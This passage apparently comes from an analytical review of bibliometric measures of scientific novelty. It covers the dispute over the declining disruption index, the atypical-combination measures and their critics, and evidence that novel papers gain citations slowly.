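One explanation for the fall is that reference lists have grown longer. Besides their simulation, Petersen and colleagues used a natural experiment at *PNAS*, a general science journal. In 2011 it began publishing some articles in a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. Authors chose the format, and the journal reviewed both kinds in the same way. Among 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015, the longer ones had 57 references on average and the others 41, while team sizes and citation counts were nearly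 the same. The longer articles had scores closer to zero, and the difference in reference lists accounted for all of the gap. It is implausible that the extra pages made authors less innovative. However, Petersen and colleagues compared only how far scores were from zero, not their sign, so the experiment confirms the problem with n_k but doesn't show whether later authors have become more likely to cite a paper together with its sources.

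Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for references, citations and number of authors. The remaining change over time was a tiny increase, about 0.06 of a standard deviation. But the sample begins fifty years after Park, Leahey and Funk's and misses the period in which they found the steepest fall.

The other objection is about missing data. A paper with no recorded references has no n_j and no n_k, so its score is exactly 1 once anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in the 2023 data. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the published histogram, although they were still in the averages. Holst and colleagues could not see the reference lists in those data, so they used SciSciNet,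 the open collection described earlier, where 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Of 100 such papers that they looked up, 93 did have references in the original document. Records with missing references become rarer over time. Without the papers that score 1, the decline almost disappears, and Holst and colleagues conclude that it mostly reflects improvements in record-keeping.

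The 972,161 papers that score 1 make up only 4.3% of the 22.5 million in the sample, but they add 0.043 to the overall average. Park, Leahey and Funk give the score of an average paper as 0.040. If both figures describe the same set of papers, the papers that score 1 account for the entire average, and the other papers average slightly less than zero.

### The reply

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) answer in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when they remove every paper without references. Using SciSciNet, as their critics did, they find that the average paper fell by 15.53 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. That is slightly more than the shift towards citing older work over the same period (13.21 points) and about half the growth in team size (27.96 points). They also reanalysed the original data with Holst and colleagues' regression,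 which adds a separate term for papers with no references. The adjusted score fell by 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

They have a good case against the critics' data. SciSciNet has about three times as many papers without references as the databases they used, and much of the excess is not research, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked by hand, 48 also appear in the Web of Science, which had correct references for 45 of them, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three. So the 93% figure reflects problems in SciSciNet much more than problems in the data behind the original result. But this defence does not explain the 972,161 perfect scores, which came from the original data.

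The two sides' results on excluding these papers conflict less than their tone suggests. Most scores lie very close to zero, so a shift too small to notice on a graph of averages can move a paper past a large share of the others. Park and colleagues can therefore find a drop of 15 percentile points where Holst and colleagues see a nearly flat line. Petersen and colleagues criticize percentiles in general for this sensitivity to small shifts.

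The dispute over random networks is more informative. Park, Leahey and Funk had shuffled the citations in their data at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. Holst and colleagues found that the average score falls in the shuffled networks almost exactly as it does in the real ones. Park and colleagues reply that this is expected because the shuffling effectively preserves n_k. When they leave n_k out of the formula, the real networks still show a decline and the shuffled ones do not. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that something about citing behaviour has changed, but it also implies that much of the fall in the ordinary index would have happened even if authors had picked their references at random. The remaining change, in how often people cite a paper together with its sources, is smaller, and Petersen and colleagues suggest that more self-citation,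 or easier browsing from one paper's references to the next, could produce it without any loss of originality.

*Nature* published the critique in August 2026 under a more cautious title, in which data errors "can partially drive" the decline, together with the reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst and colleagues say they have reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that their criticism still holds, while Funk says they did the reconstruction improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check because the Web of Science is not open.

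### How much other studies add

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend, and the large majority report a decline. Three of its five authors wrote the 2023 paper, so the list comes from one side of the debate, though it does include studies that disagree. The number of studies is also weak evidence because most of them use the same index or a close variant, and so would share any flaw in it. Studies that don't use citations are more useful. One analysis of the text of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others find declines in car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints. Citation inflation can't affect those results, but these products are very different from scientific papers.

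The inventory lists exceptions, with disruption rising in fetal surgery, in economics papers related to machine learning after 2010, and in AI research after 2014. AI was growing very fast in those years, so its scores should have fallen if size alone held disruption down. Park and colleagues regard such cases as typical of young or rapidly changing fields, which would make a field's stage of development more important than its number of papers. However, disruption in AI patents declined over the past two decades in nearly every subcategory, so the exception may not extend beyond academic papers.

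The inventory also cites an analysis of 41 million papers by Li and co-authors, in which the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. Chu and Evans found a similar range between fields of 1,000 papers and fields of 100,000. The two results may largely be the same trend, since one analysis groups papers by date and the other by field size.

In the same analysis, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable for six decades, and their share fell because science added many other papers. This stability resembles Rescher's steady rate of first-rate discoveries. The count shows no yearly increase in disruptive papers from all the extra papers published since 1965, but it may understate what one more researcher adds. It uses a threshold on D, and longer reference lists push papers below any positive threshold. If papers as original as those of 1965 now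 get lower scores, the true number of disruptive papers has risen.

### Whether a high score means a new idea

Even with complete records and reference lists of constant length, the index would still measure citing habits. The evidence that it also identifies important departures from earlier work comes mostly from people who developed it. Li and colleagues asked 20 researchers in nine disciplines to name papers that had broken with earlier work and papers that had extended it. Among the 190 nominations, the disruptive papers scored 0.21 on average and the consolidating ones −0.011. The index separated the two groups fairly well, with a randomly chosen disruptive paper outscoring a randomly chosen consolidating one 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83).

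This test uses famous papers at the two extremes, so it provides little evidence about the millions of papers with scores near zero, where fields are compared. It may also favor older papers. Petersen and colleagues object to a well-known pair of examples, the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA (a score of 0.96) and the 2001 paper on the human genome (−0.017), because the first cites 6 earlier works and the second cites 452.

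A dispute that began in 2026 tests the index on more ordinary papers. In *Science*, Cui and colleagues studied 12.5 million scientists active between 1960 and 2020. They found that scientists produce less disruptive work as they age, and that countries with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, have a larger share of disruptive papers than countries with older workforces, such as the United States and Japan (summarised in Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*).

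Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, redrew the country comparison from the study's data and labelled the countries left unnamed in the published figure. Iraq came first, with positive disruption scores for 57.5% of its papers, and Nigeria second, with 56%. India was 26th with 34.3% and China 66th with 26.9%. Age cannot explain the gap between Iraq and China, because their scientists have nearly the same average career length, a little over five years. The size of a country's research system is a more likely explanation. The ten countries with the highest shares averaged 1,836 publications, and the ten with the lowest averaged 27,196. Across all countries, the correlation between disruption and number of publications is weak (about −0.2), but it has the same direction as Chu and Evans's result for fields.

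Few people would conclude from Iraq's score that it has the most innovative science in the world. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the circumstances of small or poorly funded research systems, or a habit of citing local work instead of the international papers it draws on. For example, a Nigerian study of a crop disease might cite the standard American papers, and later Nigerian studies might cite only that study. It would then score high because local researchers had found a closer example to cite, even though nothing else had changed for the standard papers.

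There is also a statistical reason why little-cited papers would have positive scores more often. Suppose that, throughout science, 60% of the papers that cite a given paper also cite one of its sources. A paper with one citation then has a 40% chance of a positive score. A paper with nine citations gets a positive score only if at least five of them cite it without its sources, which has a 27% chance of happening. For a paper with 101 citations, the chance is about 2%. Papers with few citations therefore look much more disruptive as a group, even though citing behaviour is the same in all three cases. Larrègue and Gingras make a related point with a paper whose score depends on only three later papers, two of which cite it without its sources. It scores 0.33, which is higher than the average for the breakthroughs that scientists nominated.

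This could also affect the comparison of fields, including the result that n_k does not affect. A paper's expected citations do not depend on the size of its field, but they have risen over time. Petersen and colleagues report that the median paper received 2 citations in its first five years in the 1980s and 9 by the 2000s. The years when a subject is small are mostly its early ones, so some of the drop from 49% to 13% may have occurred simply because papers received more citations. One could check this by comparing papers from fields of different sizes that were published in the same year and have the same number of citations and references. If the share of positive scores were still several times higher in small fields, the case that they leave more room for replacing old work would be much stronger than it is now. The raw share is not enough to support that claim, because by the same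 reasoning the country data would show that Iraq is a better place than China to do original science.

### Small teams and small fields

People who argue for working in small fields sometimes cite the 2019 study by Wu, Wang and Evans, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. It found that papers with few authors had higher disruption scores than papers with many. Chu and Evans took their scores from the same data, so any faults in those scores affect both studies.

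Team size is an unreliable predictor of the disruption score. Larger teams write papers with longer reference lists, which lower the score. In their 2023 paper, Petersen and colleagues analysed 3 million articles from 1990 to 2009 and separated the effect of team size from that of reference count. Going from 5 references to 50 lowered the score by about 0.06, while going from one author to ten raised it by about 0.01, the opposite of the 2019 finding. Their later analysis again found a slight rise with team size, of 0.09 standard deviations between two authors and 25. They also criticise the 2019 study for working mainly with percentiles, which make small differences look large. Wu and colleagues object that the later analysis left out papers with fewer than 10 references, where disruptive work may be more common. Neither side's figures suggest that team size strongly affects how original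 a paper is.

A team's size is the number of authors on a paper, and a field's size is the number of papers on related topics. Three people writing about breast cancer are a small team in a very large field, and a trial of a treatment for a rare disease may need forty authors in a field with a few dozen papers a year. If small teams do produce more disruptive work, a researcher can get that benefit by working with two colleagues on a popular topic, so the finding is no reason to change topics. But because new fields tend to start with small teams, it is a reason to distrust comparisons between fields that ignore team size.

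## Unusual combinations of earlier work and highly cited papers

A paper's reference list is available on the day of publication, whereas a disruption score requires years of later citations. If new ideas are often new combinations of old ones, a paper that cites an unusual mix of sources may contain something original. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, measured how unusual these mixes were in 17.9 million papers from 1950 to 2000. They concluded that papers are most likely to become highly cited when most of their combinations of sources are conventional and a few are unusual.

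### How the measure works

The calculation starts with pairs of references. Uzzi and colleagues use the example of a 1980 paper on making compounds found in cannabis, which cites eleven papers and a thesis. They exclude the thesis because it is not in the Web of Science, and the eleven papers form 55 pairs. They then replace each cited paper with the journal that published it. Three of the eleven appeared in *Tetrahedron*, a chemistry journal, and two in *Experientia*, so this reference list contains the pair *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* six times. Repeating this for every paper published in 1980 gives a total for each pair of journals.

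Raw counts would be misleading, because journals with many citations often appear together by chance. Uzzi and colleagues therefore made ten artificial copies of the citation network, in which they swapped references between papers at random. Each paper kept the same number of references and citations, from the same years, but its links now went to random papers from any field. The average count for a journal pair in these ten networks is the number that chance would predict, and the pair's score is

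z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the ten random counts

In 1980, authors cited *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* 454 times, compared with 256 expected by chance. The pair's z-score is 21.55, which makes it conventional. *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* appeared together less often than expected, and their z-score of −17.67 makes them an atypical pair. The expected count depends heavily on how often the journals are cited. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* appeared together 469 times, slightly more than *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*, but both are cited so often that 3,147 joint citations were expected by chance.

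Each paper now has a z-score for each pair of its references, and two numbers summarise these scores. The median measures conventionality, and a paper counts as highly conventional if its median is in the upper half of all papers' medians. The 10th percentile measures what Uzzi and colleagues call tail novelty. A paper has tail novelty if its 10th percentile is below zero, so roughly a tenth or more of its pairs are atypical.

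A paper can have tail novelty with very few unusual sources. A paper with 40 references has 780 pairs of references. If three references come from a distant field, they form 111 pairs with the other 37, or 14% of the total. If those pairs are all atypical, the paper has tail novelty, while its median still depends almost entirely on the other 37 references.

"Low conventionality" is relative. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median z-score above 99.5 and only 2.67% had a median below zero, so nearly all the papers in the less conventional half still relied mainly on sources that authors often cite together.

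### The four hit rates

Uzzi and colleagues defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% by citations in its first eight years. The table shows their results for papers published from 1990 to 2000. The last column, which is not in the original, is each category's share of papers multiplied by its hit rate and divided by the total.

| Type of paper | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
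|---|---|---|---|
| High conventionality, tail novelty | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
| High conventionality, no tail novelty | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
| Low conventionality, tail novelty | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Low conventionality, no tail novelty | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

The best category has nearly twice the average hit rate, but it is so small that it accounts for only about 12% of all hits (0.61 out of 5.03 per 100 papers). Half of all hits are conventional papers with no tail novelty, and most of the highly cited papers contain no unusual combinations.

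The published shares of the two categories with tail novelty add up to 32.7% of papers, but the text of the article gives 40.7% for the 1990s. If the higher figure is right and splits between the two categories in the same proportions, the best category's share of hits rises to about 14%, which makes little difference.

The table also shows that tail novelty and high conventionality are each associated with more hits, whether or not the other is present. Tail novelty goes with 3.29 more hits per 100 among highly conventional papers and 3.28 more among the others. High conventionality goes with about 3.8 more hits per 100, with or without tail novelty. Papers with both features do best because they have both advantages. "Balance" is a slightly misleading description of this result, because unusual sources do not seem to help more when the rest of the reference list is conventional.

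If these differences were causal, an author who wrote 30 highly conventional papers, perhaps a career's work, would average 2.7 hits with tail novelty and 1.7 without it. But the differences may have other causes. Well-funded groups, for example, may have both the contacts to borrow from other fields and the reputation to attract citations.

Uzzi and colleagues also ran regressions that adjust for differences between fields. They divided papers into eleven groups by conventionality and three by number of authors, and analysed each of the 33 combinations separately. In all 33, papers with tail novelty were hits more often than papers without it. The hit rate rose with conventionality until between the 85th and 95th percentiles and then fell, so it was highest among papers far more conventional than the typical paper, which was already very conventional. The pattern was similar when a hit meant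 the top 1% or 10%, and in every decade from the 1950s on.

Larger teams used unusual combinations more often. Tail novelty appeared in 36.1% of papers by one author, 39.8% of papers by two and 49.7% of papers by three or more, while conventionality did not differ significantly. Papers by teams were also more likely to be highly cited at almost any mix of novelty and conventionality. The novelty percentages are not adjusted for field, and laboratory sciences have larger teams and different citing habits. The higher novelty of larger teams also contrasts with the disputed 2019 finding that small teams have higher disruption scores. If both results hold, the two measures probably capture different kinds of originality.

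### Whether differences between fields explain the pattern

The four hit rates in the table pool all fields, and a hit is a paper in the top 5% of the whole database by citations. Because citing habits differ between fields, biology will have a higher hit rate than computer science regardless of which earlier work its papers combine. If biology papers also tend to have more conventional reference lists, conventionality will appear to raise the hit rate even if it has no effect within biology.

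To address this, the study's supplement ranks the four categories separately in each of 243 subjects, with hits defined within the subject. Papers that combined high conventionality with tail novelty had the highest hit rate in 64.4% of subjects and ranked first or second in 86.3%. Papers with neither ranked last in 70.4%. If the categories made no difference, each would rank first in about a quarter of subjects.

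Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects*, reproduced the overall pattern with slightly different methods, but argued that it depends strongly on discipline and journal. For instance, physics relies mainly on typical combinations, while multidisciplinary journals appear in atypical ones much more often. They also stressed that the category that did best overall ranked first in "only" 64.4% of subjects.

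The 64.4% figure is weaker evidence against the pattern than it appears. The best category came third in 3.6% of subjects but last in 10.1%, which would be odd if its true hit rate varied smoothly between subjects. A likely explanation is that some subjects had so few papers in this category that none was a hit. With ten papers and a true hit rate of 9%, the chance of no hits is almost 40%.

The point about journals is more serious. Boyack and Klavans found that 20 journals accounted for 15.9% of all the pairs they counted, and that three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of the atypical pairs, according to *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a general science journal publishes mostly biology. Authors will cite it together with a meteorology journal less often than chance predicts, because few of its articles are about weather. A paper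 on storms that cites one of those few articles alongside the meteorology journal then has an atypical pair, even though both sources are about storms. If the general journal is prestigious, papers that cite it may tend to be on topics that attract many citations. Some of the advantage of tail novelty could then come from citing famous journals rather than combining distant ideas.

Bradley and colleagues go further and question the random networks themselves. The original method lets a reference from any field replace a physics reference if the publication years match. In their test, a set of applied physics papers from 1985 contained one reference to genetics before the shuffle and 1,496 afterwards. About 80% of the references in physical science papers go to other physical science papers, but the shuffle would give about 35%. Against such an unrealistic baseline, almost any two physics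 journals will look like a conventional pair, because physicists cite physics far more often than the shuffle would.

Bradley and colleagues therefore shuffled references only within a discipline, using applied physics, immunology and metabolism in 1985, 1995 and 2005, with 1,000 random networks for each. The predicted counts of journal pairs fitted the real ones about twice as well as before, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. In immunology, 28.6% of journal pairs switched between conventional and atypical.

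The ranking of the categories changed as well. For the 1995 papers, with a hit defined as the top 1%, conventional papers without tail novelty did best in immunology and metabolism, while less conventional papers with tail novelty did best in applied physics. The original pattern returned when Bradley and colleagues analysed the whole database. This suggests that the pattern is not a general rule about what makes a paper successful within its field, at least in these three disciplines.

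Results for single disciplines are not very stable. Applied physics had only about 180 papers in the top 1% for 1995, divided among four categories, which Bradley and colleagues say was too few for a valid test. With hits defined as the top 10%, the original best category came second in applied physics in 1995, with 10.9 hits per 100 papers against 12.3 for the leading category, but it came first in 1985 and 2005. The metabolism data are harder to dismiss because they cover more than a fifth of the papers in the database.

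The two baselines also measure different kinds of novelty. Shuffling across all of science tests whether a combination is unusual for scientists in general, so it is sensitive to borrowing from distant fields. Shuffling within immunology mostly picks up links between branches of immunology, because it tests whether immunologists rarely make the combination. Borrowing from distant fields could increase a paper's citations even if linking nearby branches does not. Bradley and colleagues leave separating these two kinds of novelty to future work and do not claim that their own baseline is realistic.

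### Whether an atypical pair means a new idea

In Uzzi and colleagues' data for 1995, 39.3% of journal pairs from different fields were atypical, compared with 8.5% of pairs from the same field. They emphasise that most cross-field pairs are still conventional, so their measure provides information that a simple count of disciplines does not.

Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) are less convinced by the measure. In *New and atypical combinations*, they tested it on 230,854 articles in eight physics journals, checking it against established indicators of interdisciplinarity and a set of articles related to Nobel Prizes or listed as milestones by the American Physical Society. They found that atypicality overlaps with interdisciplinarity and suggest reassessing the policy evidence that relies on such novelty indicators.

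An overlap would matter because work between disciplines isn't always new. A small field between two large ones can have atypical combinations for decades. Suppose a physics journal and a medical journal each receive 1% of all references in science. By chance, one in 10,000 pairs of references would cite the first journal and then the second (0.01 × 0.01). Suppose also that one paper in 2,000 is about medical physics, and that each journal receives a tenth of the references in those papers. One in 100 of the pairs in those papers would then combine the two journals, but because the field is so small, these would make up only one in 200,000 pairs across science. If no other field combines these journals, the observed count is a twentieth of the expected one, and the pair is strongly atypical, even though medical physicists routinely cite both journals. The pair would stop being atypical if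 the field grew twentyfold, even if its authors' citing habits stayed the same. So for fields like this one, tail novelty partly measures how small the field is.

Experts' opinions of individual papers offer a more direct check. In *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) used F1000Prime, a service on which experts recommended biomedical papers and labelled them with terms such as "new finding" or "confirmation", to test a revised version of the measure on 23,206 papers from 2013 to 2015. Lee, Walsh and Wang's revision divides the observed count by the expected count instead of computing a z-score, and takes the 10th percentile as before.

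A paper one standard deviation higher on this score had 7% more "new finding" labels, 18% more for an interesting hypothesis, 29% more for a technical advance and 59% more for a new drug target. It had 13% fewer labels for confirming earlier results. All of these differences are in the direction one would hope for. (The same test gave much poorer results for a rival measure from Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, which looks for journals that nobody has cited together before.)

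Bornmann and colleagues conclude that the score is suitable for measuring novelty, but their results support a weaker claim. The score predicts the labels very poorly for any single paper. The pseudo R², a rough measure of fit that approaches 100% for near-perfect prediction, is below 3% for every label. The "new finding" label also hardly distinguishes papers, since about 70% of them had it. The strongest result, for drug targets, might again partly reflect interdisciplinarity, since such papers cite both biology and pharmacology. The experts may also have known how often others had cited a paper. The test covers only the unusual part of the reference list, so it provides no evidence about conventionality or the mix of the two.

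Papers with a higher novelty score were 10% less likely to be labelled "controversial", the experts' term for work that challenges established dogma. Disruption scores are supposed to detect this kind of originality. A paper can introduce a useful technique from another field without contradicting anyone, and a paper that overturns a theory may cite the same sources as the papers it opposes.

References are also an imperfect record of where ideas come from. Bornmann and colleagues describe an earlier interview study in which researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics attributed their ideas to practical problems, conversations with colleagues and exchanges with other disciplines. They used references mainly to place their ideas in the field. Uzzi and colleagues give the example of Newton, who used calculus to develop his theory of gravitation but presented it in the geometry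 that his readers already accepted. A conventional reference list may therefore show only how an author chose to present an unconventional idea.

### One unusual ingredient or an isolated topic

Both groups of critics reproduced the pattern across science as a whole, but their work weakens the claim that one mix of sources works best in nearly every field and the assumption that an atypical pair of journals reliably indicates a new idea. Even if both were true, the study would provide little evidence about neglected topics, because it measures the mix of sources within a paper, not the number of people working on its subject.

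Suppose a cancer researcher applies a method from statistical physics to tumour growth, in a paper that cites 37 works on cancer and three on physics. The paper has high conventionality and probably tail novelty, which would put it in the best category. The physics method makes the combination unusual, but the paper is still about one of the most popular topics in science and has a very large potential audience.

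A second researcher might study a rare plant disease on which a few dozen people publish in the same three specialist journals. They cite these journals together far more often than chance predicts, so their papers count as highly conventional with no tail novelty. Routine cancer research papers fall into the same category, and its hit rate of 5.82 per 100 is an average over both. A third researcher might work on an equally neglected topic between two large fields, as in the medical physics example, and have tail novelty in every paper. Since papers on neglected topics can fall into different categories, none of the four hit rates measures how often such papers become highly cited.

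People who recommend neglected areas may have in mind work that draws on sources hardly anyone combines. Such work would mostly be in the 2.67% of papers with a median below zero. The published hit rates include these papers in the less conventional half, where they make up only about one paper in twenty. Some may not appear at all, because the method ignores references to books and anything else outside the database, and a new area without its own journals may depend on those sources.

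The results on conventionality are, if anything, a mild reason to expect fewer citations for papers far from established literatures. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that part of the pattern may reflect the advantage of doing something distinctive within the mainstream, where scientists are currently paying attention. A larger audience is a good reason to expect more citations within eight years, but not to expect more counterfactual impact.

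## How long novel papers wait for recognition, and how often they fail

Uzzi and colleagues counted citations over eight years, which may be too short for papers that are slow to gain recognition. Wang and colleagues followed papers from 2001 for fifteen years, using a rival measure of novelty that did poorly against experts' labels. They tested whether papers that combine sources for the first time are more likely to become hits, more likely to fail, and slower to gain citations.

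### First-time combinations

Authors may have cited an atypical pair of journals together many times, only less often than chance predicts. Wang and colleagues count only pairs that no earlier paper had cited together since 1980. They give more weight to pairs of distant journals, and treat two journals as close if authors often cite them alongside the same third journals. For journals A and B, let a_i and b_i be the numbers of papers in the previous three years that cite each of them together with journal i. The similarity of A and B is

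cos(A, B) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

and a paper's novelty score is the sum of 1 − cos(A, B) over all the new pairs in its reference list. Suppose papers cited A with three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and B with the same three journals 6, 2 and 3 times. The similarity is 33 / (5.83 × 7), or 0.81, so the pair adds only 0.19 to the score. If no journal had ever appeared with both, the pair would add 1.

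One of the 2001 biochemistry papers with the highest novelty scores was about valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Nobody knew how the drug worked. The paper connected research on the drug with research on an enzyme that helps to switch genes off, and found that the drug blocks this enzyme. It cites 42 journals, which form 861 pairs, nine of them new. One new pair is *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. The two journals had a similarity of 0.12, so the pair adds 0.88 to the paper's total score of 6.89.

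About 89% of the 661,643 papers in the sample contain no new pair of journals and so score zero. Wang and colleagues call a paper highly novel if its score is in the top 1% for its subject, and moderately novel if it has at least one new pair but a lower score. The median highly novel paper has seven new pairs, and the median moderately novel paper has one. About 96% of new pairs join journals from different disciplines, but fewer than 8% of the pairs that cross disciplines are new, so the measure is much more selective than a count of interdisciplinary papers.

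The score favours papers with long reference lists, because citing more journals creates more pairs (ten journals form only 45). It also excludes any new pair that no other paper repeats within the next three years. This rule is meant to remove accidental combinations, but it also removes real ideas that nobody took up, which are the clearest failures. Wang and colleagues report similar results without the rule, and when they divide the score by the number of pairs.

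### Hits and failures after fifteen years

Over fifteen years, 3.14% of highly novel papers reached the top 1% of their subject by citations, compared with 0.90% of papers with no new pairs. Most of this gap disappears after adjusting for subject, number of authors, international collaboration and length of reference list. The adjusted odds of reaching the top 1% are 57% higher for highly novel papers, which would raise a 0.90% chance to about 1.4%. In the same regression, doubling the number of references more than doubles those odds, so a long reference list predicts success better than a high novelty score does.

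The evidence that novel papers fail more often is weaker. Wang and colleagues divided papers into the top 10%, the middle 80% and the bottom 10% by citations. Compared with papers that have no new pairs, highly novel papers had 18% higher odds of being in the top group instead of the middle one, and 15% higher odds of being in the bottom group. If an ordinary paper has a 10% chance of landing in each extreme group, a highly novel paper has about an 11% chance of each. The estimate for the bottom group is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 28%. Moderately novel papers were slightly less likely than ordinary ones to end up in the bottom group.

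Wang and colleagues describe this profile as "high risk/high gain", but among published papers the risk looks small. Highly novel papers received about 16% more citations on average, and the dispersion of their citation counts was 18% higher. The higher dispersion did not hold up in the social sciences or the humanities. The risk of novel work is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the data include only papers that reached a journal. If a researcher spends two years trying to connect two fields and finds nothing worth publishing, the data don't include that project.

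The extra citations came from other fields. When Wang and colleagues counted only citations from outside a paper's own subject, highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being in the top 1%. When they counted only citations from within it, highly novel papers had no advantage, and moderately novel papers had about 10% lower odds than ordinary ones. A neglected topic with few specialists can still have a large outside audience if its papers use sources that people in other fields know and offer something they can use. A paper that cites only the topic's own journals will usually have no new journal pairs, and this study is no evidence that it will find readers elsewhere.

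### The first few years

The advantage of highly novel papers takes time to appear. The table compares their odds of being in the top 1% with those of papers with no new pairs, for citation windows of different lengths. Each window includes the year of publication, so a three-year window covers 2001 to 2003.

| Citation window | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27% lower | 24% lower |
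| 2 years | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 years | no clear difference | 10% lower |
| 5 years | 17% higher | no clear difference |
| 10 years | 43% higher | 9% higher |
| 15 years | 57% higher | 13% higher |

Recognition of novel papers is delayed by a few years. Highly novel papers catch up with other papers by the third year and are ahead by the fourth, while moderately novel papers have no clear advantage until the ninth. This is partly because citations from other fields arrive later for all papers, and novel papers depend on them more. But novel papers also start behind in their own fields and catch up slowly, so the lag in citations from other fields explains only part of the delay.

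After the same adjustments, novel papers also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, by about 17% for highly novel papers and about 10% for moderately novel ones. Because impact factors depend on early citations, editors who want to raise their journal's impact factor have a reason to reject novel papers. Wang and colleagues also mention that reviewers may be conservative, or that authors may not submit their novel papers to leading journals. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

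A lower-ranked journal might itself delay recognition, so Wang and colleagues split the papers by whether their journal was in the top tenth of its subject by impact factor. The delay appeared even in these leading journals, where highly novel papers had about 32% lower odds of a hit than other papers after two years and about 32% higher odds after fifteen. In the other journals, highly novel papers had no clear disadvantage even at the start, and after fifteen years their odds of a hit were 2.4 times those of other papers. One possible reason is that leading journals reject many novel papers that later do well, which would raise the average quality of the novel papers published elsewhere.

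Wang and colleagues argue that quality alone does not explain why novel papers start slowly but end up ahead, because low quality could explain only the slow start and high quality only the later lead. However, they have no independent measure of quality to test this with.

Proposals for novel work also seem to do worse. Wang and colleagues describe a field experiment at an American medical school by Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016), who measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its pairs of medical subject terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals. These scores are not necessarily mistaken, though they are often called a bias against novelty. An evaluator who cares about the chance that a project works might reasonably mark down an untested combination, and showing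 that the scores are too low would require knowing how the proposals turned out.

### How the window can change the ranking

An invented example shows why the length of the citation window matters so much when a few papers account for most of the success. Suppose researchers write 100 papers using a familiar strategy and 100 using a novel one. After fifteen years, each paper has 10, 40 or 400 citations. Papers using the familiar strategy receive 30% of their citations in the first three years, and papers using the novel one receive 10%.

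| | Familiar strategy | Novel strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with 10 citations after 15 years | 30 | 60 |
| Papers with 40 citations after 15 years | 69 | 35 |
| Papers with 400 citations after 15 years | 1 | 5 |
| Median after 15 years | 40 | 10 |
| Mean after 15 years | 34.6 | 40 |
| Mean after 3 years | 10.4 | 4 |
| Papers with over 100 citations after 3 years | 1 | 0 |

After fifteen years, the typical novel paper has a quarter as many citations as the typical familiar one, but the novel strategy has a higher mean and produces five times as many extreme successes. After three years, however, the familiar strategy looks better on every measure. Its mean is more than twice as high, and it has produced the only paper with over 100 citations. A hiring committee judging by three years of citations would choose the familiar strategy even if it cared only about extreme successes.

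In the example, a researcher who writes ten papers with the novel strategy has a 40% chance that at least one will reach 400 citations, compared with about 10% for the familiar strategy. The remaining 60% of researchers using the novel strategy would have no paper that successful, and most of their papers would have fewer citations than the typical familiar paper.

Wang and colleagues found much smaller differences than these. In their data, highly novel papers catch up within three years, so a three-year window hides their advantage but does not reverse the ranking. It does reverse the ranking for moderately novel papers, and a two-year window reverses it for both groups.

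Other studies disagree about whether novelty lowers average citations. According to Wang and colleagues, Fleming found in 2001 that patents with unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations on average but that their citation counts varied more, which is closer to the example. Azoulay and co-authors found fewer citations for papers with unusual pairs of medical subject terms. In biochemistry, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans found that papers introducing new chemicals or new links between chemicals received more citations on average, varied more and were more likely to reach the top 1%. The evidence that novelty raises the chance of an extreme result is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers the typical result.

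### Whether novel papers replace older work

A novel paper can collect citations for fifteen years without displacing older work. In *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) used the disruption index to test whether papers with unusual combinations of sources displace older ones. They measured novelty with the median z-score, so a paper counts as highly novel only if about half or more of its pairs of sources are atypical. About 61% of highly novel papers had positive disruption scores, compared with 36% of conventional papers.

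Highly novel papers in this sense are rare, at 2.3% of the total, and their share fell from 3.9% in 1970 to 1.4% in 2000. Across all papers, the correlation between conventionality and disruption was only −0.05. Older papers tend to have higher disruption scores, so age could explain part of the gap in disruption if the two percentages compared pool papers from different years. Age cannot explain all of it, because in each of the 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000 groups, the more novel papers received a larger share of their citations from papers that cited them without citing their sources.

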